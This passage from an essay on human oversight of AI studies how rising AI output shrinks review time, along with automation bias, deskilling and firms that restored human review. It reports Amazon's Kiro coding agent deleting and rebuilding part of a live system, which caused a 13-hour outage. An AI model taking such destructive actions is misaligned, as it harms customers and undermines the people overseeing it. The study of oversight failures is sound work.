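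Staff often cannot see how close they are to that limit, because a well-designed system has several defenses. If someone skips one check, the others still work and nothing goes wrong, which makes the skipped check look unnecessary. Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on which checks other people have dropped. Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping business had made separate decisions about the ship's stability, passenger numbers, schedule and docking procedure. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could easily see how the decisions combined.

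A firm can repeatedly save money by removing safety checks without having an accident, even if each cut doubles the risk. Suppose its chance of an accident is 0.1% in the first quarter and doubles every quarter as it removes more checks. By the sixth quarter the chance is 3.2%, but the firm still has a 94% chance of having gone all six quarters without an accident. Its managers would then have a year and a half of results that seemed to show the cuts were safe. If the risk stayed at 3.2% a quarter from then on, the firm would have an even chance of an accident within a little over five years.

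Rasmussen blamed competition for much of this drift, but one of his examples was Chernobyl, a Soviet power station with no competitors. Pressure to save money or meet a target can evidently cause drift without competition. He also worked backward from disasters, so his examples leave out organizations that made similar cuts and never had an accident. Uber's case calls for the same caution, since a second operator in its test car might not have prevented the fatal crash.

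### From six minutes to one

Suppose a reviewer spends six minutes on each case and handles ten an hour. The firm installs an AI system that prepares cases much faster and now gives her 60 an hour. She has one minute for each, but the firm still records each one as "reviewed by a person". In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the problem as a condition that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time available. Here, 60 cases at six minutes each need 360 minutes of review every hour, and the firm supplies 60.

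The effect on errors depends on how quickly she can find them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). Assume κ is 5 minutes and 2% of cases contain a serious error.

| Over 100 hours of review | Six minutes a case | One minute a case |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 6,000 |
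| Serious errors in them | 20 | 120 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 18% |
| Errors caught | 14 | 22 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 98 |

Sixteen times as many errors now get through review. The reviewer also catches more errors than before, so a manager who counts only the errors caught would conclude that review had improved.

American patent examiners provide evidence from real work, because they get less time for each application when they are promoted. Wasserman, in *Responses to Questions for the Record*, told the US Senate that each promotion cuts their hours by roughly 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions and found that they scrutinized applications less and granted more of them after being promoted. Promoted examiners have more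 experience and might need less time, but according to Naito's summary of the research, the patents they granted were of lower average validity. The reviewer in the example lost 83% of her time, far more than an examiner loses in one promotion.

### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the system because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labeling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favorably.

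Wrong advice from AI can mislead experts too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any. According to the review, people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and giving them the system's reasons does not reliably help.

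*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect among medical experts examining tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their initial judgment to match the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct judgment, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With only 38 such cases, the experiment gives at best a rough estimate of the effect.

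People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice from AI more often than they followed incorrect advice. However, the experiment did not test whether people notice problems the system fails to mention. Noticing them matters more for a reviewer who sees mostly correct output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

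Some people check less on purpose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their effort to the stakes and the time available, and under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding the output. One explained, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind". Skimming a low-stakes draft may be a good use of time, but a firm that raises workloads to keep up with its rivals makes careful checking harder in every case, including the critical ones.

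### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking AI's work is becoming the scarce resource. Cheaper computing keeps reducing the cost of having AI do a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. The economists expect more tasks to become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm can still profit from using unchecked AI for these tasks if other people bear part of the risk.

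When AI makes work cheaper to produce, firms are more tempted to skip checking it, even if the check costs no more than before. Suppose a check costs $9. If producing the work costs $51, skipping the check cuts the total cost from $60 to $51, or by 15%. If AI lowers the production cost to $1, skipping the check cuts the total from $10 to $1, or by 90%. If customers cannot tell whether the work was checked, a firm that still checks would have trouble matching the price of a rival that doesn't.

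Skipping a check can also be the right decision. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*), where κ is the time a check takes, *c* is the harm from a missed error, and *R* is the time needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, all measured in minutes. If κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. A firm that bears only a tenth of the harm would set *c* at 60 and stop checking once the error rate fell to 10%. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

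Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long. In Naito's model, if the review workload grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito has in mind institutions that cannot control how much work arrives. For example, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, in a surge that the trade press linked to AI. A bank or hospital can usually decide how many cases to send through the system, but it may lose customers if it slows down.

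Firms can use AI to check AI, but Catalini and his co-authors warn that the two systems may share blind spots. The checker may also rely too much on the first system. Lijo gave an AI reviewer AI-written financial briefs, each with nine figures to check. When he told it that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. He tested one model on one task, so the result is weak evidence about other AI reviewers and no direct evidence about people.

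*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is theoretical, and the size of the gap between output and checking remains uncertain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Most of those firms had apparently kept people closely involved. The paper also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. A firm that chose between them on accuracy alone could badly misjudge how much review it would need.

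### Whether people keep the skill

A firm that wants to restore human review needs people who can still do the work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The centers used the AI in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction.

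The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% in 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI was introduced.

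In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths even without AI. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged the increase in workload and, in a later reply to letters, called the study hypothesis-generating.

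Newer evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI, but showed no clear gain or loss of skill after they stopped using it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one center for three years and also found no loss of skill. Some of that study's researchers had helped develop the AI system.

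The three studies do not show that AI usually erodes this skill. They also tested a mild form of automation, in which doctors still handled the instrument and searched for growths themselves. Staff who stop doing a task might lose more skill. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately measure doctors' performance with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with AI switched off. If practice took one working day a month, it would use about 5% of a doctor's time, and a rival hospital could save that time by skipping the practice.

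Firms may also run short of people who have learned the skill. Catalini and his co-authors call this the missing junior loop. Beginners learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so a firm that automates the routine work has fewer experts ten years later. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* cites research in which employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by around 16%. Other changes in the economy may explain part of that fall. A firm also has little reason to train beginners if rivals can hire them away afterward.

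### Firms that took work back

The Swedish payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

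Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank's union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, after the union took the dispute to a tribunal, the bank admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant and offered the staff the chance to stay.

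Both firms could easily reverse their decisions. Many people can answer customers' questions, and the bank changed course within weeks, before it had lost its experienced staff. Most of the calls also did not involve critical decisions. A hospital that had gone without its specialist pharmacists for five years would find a reversal much harder. Klarna changed course because of poor quality, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts, whereas the bank did so under pressure from a union.

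After an outage involving its AI coding agent, Kiro, Amazon kept its AI tools but made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system the previous December. This caused a 13-hour outage of a tool that customers in part of China used to track their cloud costs. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

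In March 2026, the newspaper reported that, according to an internal Amazon note, AI-assisted changes had contributed to several outages in the company's retail business. It also reported that less senior engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. It said that in that incident an engineer had followed bad advice the tool took from an outdated internal document. Even if Amazon's account is right, the failures show how a mistake can spread when safety margins are small. Narrower permissions or a second reviewer could have stopped the December change, whether a person or an AI had made it.

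A much larger failure at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 does not belong with these cases, because its published cause was a defect in the automated management of internet addresses, not code written by AI (Hall, 2026, *AI code quality*).

The added approvals may weaken over time. Hembree (2026) reports in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* that Amazon's top security engineer thinks human review breaks down under repetition. Amazon has also revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasize results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*. That may remove one reason to use AI where it does not help, but it does not guarantee anyone more time to review.

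### How automation can widen a margin

Automation can also add safety. Software can watch every transaction without tiring and enforce a limit at once, whereas staff at Knight Capital left 97 warning e-mails unread. Software can also catch errors that people miss. The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening by radiologists with AI support.

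With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. To check whether the new method also missed more dangerous cancers, the researchers counted those that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but it is still a good example of a justified reduction in workload, because the researchers compared the two methods directly and looked for the errors each had missed.

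AI can make human review faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court should rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with the assistant were 6% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. In software, some checks need little human time. *Project C2* (2026), by the Amazon engineer Brooker, describes a technique Amazon uses that combines AI with mathematical reasoning to find rare bugs that AI models miss on their own. Such methods work only where someone can state precisely what the software should do, and nobody can write a comparable specification for a fair decision on a disability claim.

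These gains weaken the claim that checking must fall behind, but they are modest compared with the reviewer's sixfold increase in cases. A 25% reduction in review time would let her handle about 13 cases an hour instead of ten. Rasmussen also warned that people adapt to safety improvements and may use up the extra margin, citing anti-lock brakes as an example. A clinic that saved 44% of its radiologists' time could use some of it for difficult scans, or it could keep cutting their time until it lost the improvement the trial measured.

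### Measuring what is left of the margin

Safety campaigns can counter pressure to cut costs, but only while someone keeps them up. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it. Firms that use AI could track four measures.

| Measure | Sign of a shrinking margin | Sign of a justified saving |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, or errors caught just before they did harm | They rise, or staff stop reporting them | They fall while staff report as carefully as before |
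| Override rate, or how often reviewers reject the system's proposal | It falls, but outside audits find as many wrong proposals as ever | It falls because audits find fewer wrong proposals |
| Review time per case | It falls for hard and easy cases alike | It falls mainly for easy cases |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | The share falls | The share holds steady or rises |

The first three measures are ambiguous on their own. A long review, for example, may mean only that a case sat open on someone's screen. Targets can also distort these measures, as when UnitedHealth's subsidiary told staff to keep nursing home stays close to the length its program predicted.

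Planted errors show what share of errors a reviewer catches, because the firm already knows the right answers. Airport security services do the same when they add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Suppose the reviewer with one minute per case catches 18 of 100 planted errors. If she also caught 22 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 120 real ones (22/0.18), of which nearly 100 got through. With only 100 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and it is too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The firm also has to remove the planted errors before they take effect.

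A firm could decide in advance that if reviewers catch less than, say, 65% of planted errors, it will give each of them fewer cases until the share recovers. The reviewer with six minutes per case would pass that test, and the one with one minute would fail it. Reviewing 100 planted cases at six minutes each takes ten hours. That is a small expense for a lender with thousands of applications a month, but giving reviewers fewer cases after a failed test could cost far more, and the lender would have to pay for it while its rivals kept approving loans in seconds.
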